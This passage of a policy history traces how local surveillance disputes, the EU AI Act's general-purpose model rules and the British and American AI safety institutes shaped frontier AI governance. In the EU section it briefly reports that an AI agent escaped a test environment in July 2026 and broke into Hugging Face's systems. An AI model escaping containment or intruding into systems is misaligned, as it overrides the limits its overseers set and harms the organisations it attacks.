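Some cities have kept their cameras. *Kyle voters could decide future of Flock cameras* (Bitonel, 2026) reports that Kyle, Texas, voted 6 to 1 to keep 47 cameras and two drones, even though outside agencies had searched its data more than 1.5 million times in under three months. Denver's mayor extended a contract that the council had unanimously rejected. In February 2026, Flock said that new customers significantly outnumbered those leaving.

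### From cancelled contracts to local laws

Cancelling a contract doesn't stop a later police chief from signing another, so some councils have gone back to the approval process that San Francisco adopted in 2019. El Paso shut down 150 cameras and required council approval for any future ones. Urbana, Illinois, now requires its council to approve new police technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. In November 2026 the council in Atlanta, Flock's home city, debated a three-tier system in which high-impact technology would need public comment or a full council vote (Llerena, 2026, *Atlanta City Council discusses new oversight for surveillance technology*).

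In Pflugerville, a suburb of Austin, a dispute over Flock surveillance cameras led the city council to make rules for AI more generally. The city cancelled its Flock contract in August 2026 after a resident found that 459 outside agencies had searched its cameras' data 1.6 million times, according to *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026). Two months later the council passed the SAFE Act, which tightens oversight of AI, surveillance tools and the city's data sharing, according to *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* (Leh, 2026).

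New Orleans had done something similar in 2020, before ChatGPT. Its surveillance ordinance included a clause that let people opt out of automated decisions based on their identity, but nobody could say which city decisions the clause covered or how a resident would opt out.

### What reached frontier AI

Direct reuse of people or legal text in governing frontier AI is hard to find. The ACLU's and EFF's accounts of the face recognition laws, MacMillan's investigation and the Institute for Justice's list mention no official who later regulated frontier models and no frontier AI law that borrowed a clause from a surveillance ordinance. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because these sources are about policing and would be unlikely to mention such cases.

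The coalition carried over to other surveillance. EFF campaigned against both face recognition and licence plate cameras. In *Public Interest Law Firm Calls on New Orleans City Council* (2025), a year before it published its list, the Institute for Justice urged New Orleans to reject police access to Project NOLA's cameras. Hofer, who drafted the Californian ordinances, was still monitoring San Francisco's compliance in 2024 as head of a watchdog group. As Baum had hoped, these people kept their knowledge and stayed active, but they worked on surveillance rather than advanced AI.

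City government also limits how much such work can contribute to governing frontier AI. A council controls what its departments buy, but even the one that passed the Pflugerville law cannot inspect a frontier developer or stop it from training a model. Larger institutions offered more promising routes from face recognition to frontier AI. The EU restricted live face recognition in the same act that covers general-purpose models, and NIST tested face recognition software long before it began working on frontier AI.

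San Francisco's method could still be useful to a frontier regulator. It requires a developer or user to explain a system before using it, and forbids its use unless the authorities approve. Frontier rules that required such approval would be much stricter than rules that only require companies to publish their safety plans. They would also face Austin's difficulty on a larger scale, because a company that could not offer a model in one place might offer it from another, and users could still reach it online.

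## 2021 to 2026: the EU AI Act, written for particular uses, takes in general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with uses such as hiring software and police cameras in mind. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then rewrote the proposal. When the Act came into force in August 2024, it also had a chapter on general-purpose models.

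### From face recognition to a list of risky uses

In January 2020 the Commission considered going further than San Francisco. Stolton (2020), in *Commission considers facial recognition ban in AI 'white paper'*, reported on a leaked draft that raised the option of a temporary ban on face recognition by both public and private bodies. By the end of the month, officials had dropped the idea of a five-year moratorium in public spaces and left any ban to the member states, according to The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*. Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* adds that the new draft no longer discussed specific duties for public administrations.

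The disputes over face recognition and automated decisions still shaped the white paper that the European Commission published in February 2020. As evidence that AI can discriminate, it cited *Gender Shades* and a study of software that predicted whether young offenders in Catalonia would reoffend, much as COMPAS did for American defendants. It generally proposed new duties only where both the sector and the particular use were risky. Healthcare is a risky sector, for example, but a fault in a hospital's appointment software would rarely be serious enough to justify a law. The exceptions, which would count as high-risk in every sector, were recruitment and other decisions affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical features.

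The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* turned this approach into tiers in April 2021:

- Prohibited: a few practices, including social scoring by governments and live biometric identification by police in public places. Police could still use it to find suspects in certain crimes or to prevent an attack.
- High-risk: AI in products such as medical devices that already needed an outside safety check, and a list of other uses, including recruitment and credit scoring.
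- Transparency only: chatbots and deepfakes, which would have to come with a notice that AI was involved.
- Minimal risk: everything else, such as spam filters, with no new duties.

A system's tier depended on its intended purpose, as in EU product safety law. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants would have to check its training data, write technical documentation, keep records and let a person oversee the results. The maker would then assess its own compliance and enter the program in a public database. Among the listed uses, only remote biometric identification needed an outside assessor. The Commission defended self-assessment partly by arguing that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and New York's later trouble with bias audits suggested that it was right about the state of expertise.

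National authorities would enforce the rules, and the Commission estimated that each country would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff. The only EU-level body would be a board to coordinate them. The proposal excluded purely military systems. The Commission had also considered binding rules for all AI regardless of risk, but preferred a targeted law that would keep companies' costs down. Most respondents to its consultation agreed.

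### Why a general-purpose model had no tier

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that can write any kind of text, and a customer uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants. Under the 2021 proposal, the customer would be selling a high-risk system and would have to account for its training data, which only the developer has seen. The developer would have no such duty, because it did not intend the model for hiring or any other use the proposal listed as high-risk.

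That problem at least involves a use on the high-risk list. Someone might also ask the model for help with a cyberattack, which no company would declare as an intended purpose. The Commission could add uses to the list later, but only within areas the law already named, so closing the gap would have required new legislation.

People with quite different concerns noticed the same flaw. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take on General Purpose AI* called it a "major loophole". *The European Union AI Act* (2024), from the economic policy institute Bruegel, explains that product safety rules work for products with a single purpose because regulators can assess the risks of that purpose. Boine and Rolnick's *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) compared trying to cover general-purpose models to forcing a square peg into a round hole.

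### Who pressed for a change, and when

The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups behind the campaign against autonomous weapons, objected early. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the institute and others raised the problem in a consultation in August 2021. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the rules on general-purpose models, so this is a participant's account. But a dated list of documents in the institute's *EU AI Act* includes a position paper from that month, 15 months before ChatGPT was released.

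The Council first responded in November 2021, under the Slovenian presidency, with a new article on general-purpose systems. The article mostly helped the makers of these systems, because under it, putting such a system on the market did not by itself bring the system under the Act. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* that the change would let companies avoid checks on the systems that most needed them, but that having an article specifically about such systems would also make it possible to regulate them without burdening the makers of simpler software.

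Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute used that opening to propose several articles to replace the Slovenian one, in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). According to the summary in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022), the institute argued that the Act should cover this kind of software by default because companies can apply it to new areas much faster than the EU can pass laws. The institute also pointed out that otherwise European companies that built products with the models, rather than the models' creators, would bear all the responsibility for safety. That was a shrewd argument to put to European governments, since most of the creators were American.

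The French presidency took the matter further in 2022, and on 6 December the Council adopted a text that included duties for providers of general-purpose systems. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the French definition, which covered systems that their providers intended to perform "generally applicable functions" such as translation, question answering or image recognition. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) warns that this wording might include methods as simple as linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. It also cites a survey in which 13% of European start-ups did not know whether the definition covered their products.

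The Council's text had a more serious defect. It extended high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, but a provider could avoid these duties by ruling out such uses in its instructions. The Future of Life Institute (2023) objected that some of the world's richest companies could avoid regulation with a declaration. The drafters were still trying to regulate models through their uses, which gave developers a reason to disclaim the high-risk ones.

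The Council adopted this text six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for ChatGPT to have influenced it much. The idea of covering general-purpose AI therefore came out of the negotiations on the Act, although ChatGPT's popularity considerably influenced the final rules.

### Parliament regulates the models themselves

In June 2023, Parliament adopted a position that added a separate category for "foundation models", which developers train on very large amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. Providers of these models would have duties regardless of how their customers used them. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that Parliament wanted to follow risks along the whole chain from developer to user. Developers would have to test a model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity before anyone knew its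 final applications.

Critics of face recognition and automated decisions had also joined the debate. During negotiations on the bill, researchers including Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* names two of the institute's researchers among the lead authors and says that more than 50 people and organisations signed. The institute had earlier taken part in New York City's dispute over automated decisions.

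The AI Now brief and the Future of Life Institute's papers made much the same demand, though their backers came from opposite sides of the quarrel Baum had tried to settle. This is close to the incompletely theorized agreement Stix and Maas had recommended, except that the two groups campaigned separately. It is also the first clear case in which people from all three narrow disputes pressed for the same rule on general-purpose models. However, the institute was concerned about advanced AI before it campaigned on weapons, so its interest can't be credited to the weapons dispute.

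### The deal of December 2023

That autumn the three institutions negotiated a common text. Gstrein and colleagues report that several member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's position, and that general-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, an appeal against exempting foundation models, argued that voluntary codes were a weak substitute for law. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

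Police use of live face recognition was another main dispute. Parliament had voted for a complete ban, while the governments wanted exceptions. The final Act allows police to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes, normally with approval from a court or an independent authority. Parliament gave up its complete ban and obtained binding rules for general-purpose models, and it may have traded one for the other. But the negotiators met in private, and the final text does not show what each side demanded for its concessions or how many of the 36 hours they spent on face recognition.

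*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes the result as a "parallel governance track" beside the tiers. The final text dropped the term "foundation model" and defined a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Every provider of such a model must:

- write technical documentation;
- give the companies that build on the model the information they need;
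- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of free, open-source models have only the last two duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", whether open or closed, must also evaluate and attack their models to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Engineers estimate this total as roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion would raise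 the total to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it.

The threshold removed the problem of intended purpose, because officials can apply it before a model has any customers. But it is only a rough guide to danger. A better training method could produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and developers can improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each question. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) identifies another difficulty, which is that the chapter covers "models" rather than AI systems in general. If future abilities come from combining many models and tools, officials will find it harder to tell which model to regulate, and the paper raises the question of how a regulator with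 scarce resources would cope.

That regulator is the AI Office, which the Commission set up by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). The Future of Life Institute had called for an EU body with that name six months earlier. The new office took on many existing officials, including its first head, Lucilla Sioli, who had run the Commission directorate that drafted the 2021 proposal. So officials who had written rules for hiring software and face recognition took charge of frontier models. This kind of direct reuse was missing from the surveillance disputes in American cities.

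Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

### A voluntary code, then fines

The Act sets out the duties of model providers in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Nearly a thousand people and organisations helped draft the code, which the AI Office published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the law. Companies that refuse must show this some other way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

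Uuk sees the code as a way to update expectations without reopening the law. It guards against lock-in better than the original tiers did, because officials can revise it as models change. But companies helped write their own standards, and anyone who thinks the code is too weak has to persuade the AI Office and the signatories as well.

The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

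Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. By then the office expected companies to have worked out whether the rules covered them, written their documentation, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the regulator, and had found the office very cooperative until then.

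The staff for this work is small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said in July 2026 that the office had 145 employees, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget, and a panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office. The office has far more expertise than New York's consumer department had for bias audits, but it supervises some of the richest companies in the world.

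That July, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Benifei, too, came to frontier models through work on a law about narrower uses.

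### The older rules fall behind

The high-risk rules were central to the 2021 proposal, but companies have still not had to follow them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council failed to agree on them in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The amendments came into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

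| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, including live face recognition by police | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

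The duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added late, will therefore have applied for 28 months before the duties for hiring software begin. The law firm CMS attributes the postponement to delays in standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities. Freshfields, another law firm, also says that companies would have lacked the technical standards needed to prove compliance. According to a parliamentary briefing cited by Gao, only 8 member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

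Critics can reasonably see this as a retreat, since a rejected job applicant will have to wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. However, the Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

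Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office now enforces the prohibitions and the transparency rules for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most of the rest. So capacity has also moved in the opposite direction from the one Baum and Aguirre hoped for, since a body that governs frontier models has taken on rules about particular uses.

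This could strain the office's staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Others will want those staff to look for unlabelled deepfakes or prohibited manipulation.

### Whether the older law helped or got in the way

Uuk argues that it helped. When ChatGPT appeared, the EU already had a bill in progress, legislators who had studied the subject, and a draft chapter on general-purpose AI. Parliament could amend the bill rather than wait for the Commission to start again. The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and the rules on models applied a year after that. If the Commission had proposed a separate law on models in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT, the same timetable would have put its duties into effect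 in early 2028. That estimate is crude, because a short law about a handful of companies might have passed faster. But such a law would also have met worse political conditions. By 2026 the Commission was postponing AI rules, and President Trump was threatening retaliation over the EU's fines on American technology companies.

The opposing case is that the Act's design wasted time and had lasting effects on the result. Legislators spent most of 2022 trying to fit models into a system based on intended uses, and produced a text whose obligations companies could avoid by writing a disclaimer. Little of that work remains in the final chapter. Legislators might have agreed on a compute threshold or a testing duty much sooner if they had drafted the law for models from the start.

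A more lasting effect of the Act's original design is its focus on products that companies put on the market. It exempts models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototypes before release. That makes sense for hiring software, which cannot affect applicants until an employer uses it. But a frontier model can do harm during testing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and a developer might use its most capable model internally for months without selling it. The systemic-risk duties apply once a model is on the market, but a law written around frontier models would probably have started with training and internal use.

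The Act seems to have helped more than it hindered. The distortions of 2022 did not last, because Parliament stopped trying to assign models to tiers and wrote separate duties for them. The original design is also hard to blame for the delay, since few governments outside the negotiations were considering binding rules for general-purpose models in 2021.

The narrow disputes had produced the risk tiers, the self-assessments and the list of sensitive uses, but these contributed little to the chapter on models. A bill still under negotiation, the officials and legislators who knew it well, and the EU's legal authority over products in its market contributed much more. The EU's readiness to regulate technology may partly explain the rules for models, because it had passed a far-reaching data protection law in 2016 and might have regulated frontier AI without ever arguing about face recognition.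 But that readiness cannot explain why the rules ended up in this law, or why they applied as early as 2025.

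## 2023 to 2026: whether attention was divided, and who built the frontier AI institutions

In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, researchers began arguing publicly over which dangers of AI deserved politicians' time. By November, Britain and the United States had both announced institutes to test frontier models, and their officials had to decide how much to draw on bodies that already dealt with narrower uses of AI.

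### The letters of spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to force them to stop if they refused. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. It also made demands familiar from the older disputes, including independent audits, a dedicated regulator and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

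The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's four listed authors, who included Timnit Gebru of *Gender Shades*, rejected the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Margaret Mitchell, another of the four, called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The pause would not have covered systems already on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), so it would have done little for people harmed by existing software such as police face recognition and hiring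 tools.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged that the harms people already felt were also crucial, but the statement did not mention them.

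The replies were sharper this time. In June, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk encouraged countries to race for AI, weakened the case for regulating companies, and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender counted wrongful arrests and the spread of surveillance among the real threats. They were thus using the dispute over face recognition as an argument against the new dispute over extinction.

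Some people thought both present harms and uncertain future ones needed urgent attention. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, belonged to a working group whose members agreed on this despite coming from different fields and holding different views, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Stix and Maas had hoped for agreements of this kind, though agreeing on a law is harder than agreeing that both kinds of harm matter.

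### Two claims about attention

Critics in 2023 claimed that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In earlier years, people had feared the reverse, that disputes over narrow AI would use up attention needed for advanced AI. Both claims could be true if the two subjects compete for the same time and money, but both could be false if interest in one kind of AI risk makes people curious about the other.

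*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the critics' argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms through effects such as more hype and investment. The argument depends on whether each effect happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. A simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the resulting rush made more people worry about extinction. The same common cause makes carry-over difficult to prove.

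### What headlines do to public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim on the public with three online experiments in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part in more than one experiment.

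Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

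The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
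| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, 69 tests of nonexistent effects would produce three or four false positives on average.

The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that looks like distraction. It was just short of statistical significance after the correction, and the larger experiment in June showed a slight rise instead. In February, headlines about extinction even made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

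This is good evidence against a simple version of the critics' claim, that frightening news makes the public forget about bias. But the participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away. They did not have to divide a budget or decide which bill to put to a vote, and months of coverage could have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result does not show what happens to political agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

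Joy Buolamwini, the other researcher behind *Gender Shades*, warned in October 2023 that prioritizing hypothetical dangers diverts money and legislators' attention from existing ones.

### Bills and hearings

Legislators' total attention to AI grew in 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced another 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and Arizona, Minnesota and Texas passed laws on AI in law enforcement. When the total grows this fast, a subject's share of bills can shrink even if the number of bills on it doesn't. For example, if bills on discrimination had fallen from 40% of the congressional total to 20%, there would still have been about 36 of them in 2023, compared with 35 in 2022.

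Two years after the quarrel, more state bills still dealt with narrow uses of AI than with frontier models. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) classified 210 bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. Bills on automated decisions and employment together made up 21.3% of the total, while those on AI safety and frontier models made up 8.3%. Biometrics, which includes face recognition, made up only 0.8%, but the count excluded changes to criminal law and would have missed most city council action.

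By 2026, state legislators were focusing on chatbots, children's safety and data centres. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots. Brennen suspects that federal pressure encouraged this focus, because President Trump's order against state AI laws exempted children's safety and data centres. Broad protection against algorithmic discrimination had almost collapsed as a legislative goal, but laws on frontier models were advancing only slowly. If worry about extinction had displaced worry about discrimination, frontier laws should have filled more of the gap.

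A US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Three covered AI legislation in general, and the other three dealt with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. None was specifically about hiring software or the police.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, concludes from the testimony that present harms were pushed to the margins, and attributes this mainly to optimism. Industry witnesses promised that AI would help cure cancer and stop climate change, and senators repeated the promises with fewer qualifications. Leach looked for common themes but did not measure how long senators spent on each, so the study cannot show how much time went to warnings about extinction.

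The hearings also offer slight evidence of the opposite problem. Christina Montgomery of IBM urged senators to regulate particular uses of AI and not "the technology itself". Older laws on automated decisions work this way, and IBM was recommending the approach as an alternative to rules for models. IBM had commercial reasons to prefer it anyway, but a respected tradition of regulating uses probably made the request sound more reasonable.

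### Money, research and summits

The critics' organisations do not seem to have lost funders' support. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also renewed its support for the research institute that Gebru had founded. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Funders might have given more without the quarrel, or less if some of them were reacting to it.

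The other side had access to much more money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute alone received over $600 million, largely in cryptocurrency. That explains some of the critics' resentment, but it does not show that the donor would otherwise have paid for bias audits.

Research on AI safety and AI ethics both grew, but safety research grew much faster. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and kept a share of roughly 5% to 7%, so safety overtook ethics without shrinking it. Most safety papers were not about catastrophe, and only 28 of the 2,182 dealt mainly with controlling AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

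Silva's evidence of displacement is stronger for companies' rules. Frontier developers publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no trigger for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. A company could still handle discrimination through other policies, but discrimination would not be among the risks that can stop a release.

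The two research communities also remained apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If the groups were equally large and people chose partners at random, the figure would be 50%. Baum had hoped that work on one set of problems would draw researchers into the other, but this had not happened on a large scale.

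International summits are probably the critics' best example, because their agendas are short. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers. The organisers said that other bodies were already dealing with bias and lost jobs. But by the Paris summit of February 2025, policymakers had moved away from existential risk, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) notes with approval.

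The evidence counts against a large, general distraction from present harms, although only the survey experiments can show causation. The claim that narrow disputes draw attention away from advanced AI remains untested. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group headlines about immediate harms, but they do not report in their article whether this made people less worried about extinction. States considered far more bills on automated decisions than on frontier models, but this is little help because nobody knows what the sponsors would otherwise have written. Researchers could test the claim properly by briefing some legislative staff on hiring software and others on an unrelated subject, then recording how much time each group gave to frontier AI over the following year.

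### Britain builds a new body

If narrow disputes had prepared the British government for frontier AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was the obvious candidate to take on the work. The government founded the centre in 2018, and in 2020 the centre published a long review of bias in automated decisions on recruitment, lending, policing and local services. By 2023 it was part of the department that was about to take responsibility for frontier models.

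In April 2023 ministers announced a separate Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, modelled on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The new taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". The Foundation Model Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

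The institute's staff came largely from AI companies and universities, and its early partners included outside groups that tested models for dangerous abilities. These tests drew little on bias audits. One recruit, Rumman Chowdhury, did come from the older disputes. She had run Twitter's machine learning ethics team, and she joined in 2023 to lead work on AI's effects on society. But when the government renamed the institute, it emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

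So the British institute's mandate and main methods did not come from a narrow dispute. The vaccine taskforce was the more important precedent, because ministers had learned from it that a small group with an outside chair, ready money and direct access to the prime minister could move faster than an ordinary department.

### The American institute inherits a laboratory

The United States put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had been testing face recognition software since 2000. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the new body in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the British summit. In the same speech she suggested that a wrongful arrest caused by biased face recognition was "existential" for the man's family. American officials were at least trying to bring the two sides of the quarrel together.

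Developers submit face recognition software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers with photographs the developers have never seen and publishes the results under the companies' names. For its 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST tested 189 programs on 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When comparing photographs of two different people, many programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some programs from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggested that more varied training data could help.

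Parts of this method suit frontier models well. Secret test material is even more important for a language model, which may have memorised published questions during training. Testing by a neutral laboratory also gives buyers a reason to believe the results. But NIST can score a face recognition test because it knows whether two photographs show the same person. There is no equivalent answer key for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and if the model fails, the tester may have asked badly.

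NIST's other inheritance was its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that tells organisations how to govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI. Congress ordered it in a law that took effect in January 2021, and NIST published two drafts in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the final version in January 2023. The dispute over automated decisions clearly influenced the framework, which lists the control of harmful bias among the qualities of trustworthy AI. In July 2024 NIST directly reused this method for generative AI, adding a supplement that covers 12 risks, from bias to help with chemical and biological weapons.

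Staff carried over too. Elham Tabassi worked on fingerprint software and biometric testing at NIST for years, then led the work on the framework. In February 2024 she became the new institute's chief technology officer. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and founded a research group on advanced AI. The American institute therefore drew its host and some senior staff from the older work, and much of its specialist knowledge from outside.

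The institute did not inherit power to compel companies, because NIST had none. Developers had voluntarily submitted their face recognition software to NIST for testing, often because a good result helped them sell it. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise signed voluntary agreements in August 2024 to let the institute test their models. But frontier developers have less to gain from a government ranking, since millions of customers already use their products.

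The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and competition. A month later, the administration told NIST in its AI plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework. Downs expected institutions to outlast public interest in the problems that produced them. The institute did survive, but it was told to drop some of the concerns it had inherited.

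### From the OECD's principles to the G7 code

The OECD's work on AI began with general interest in the technology rather than any of the three disputes. Japan raised the subject at a G7 ministers' meeting in 2016, and in May 2019 the OECD's members and six other countries adopted AI principles covering fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The G20 endorsed similar principles a month later. The OECD principles were not binding, but they gave governments common terms.

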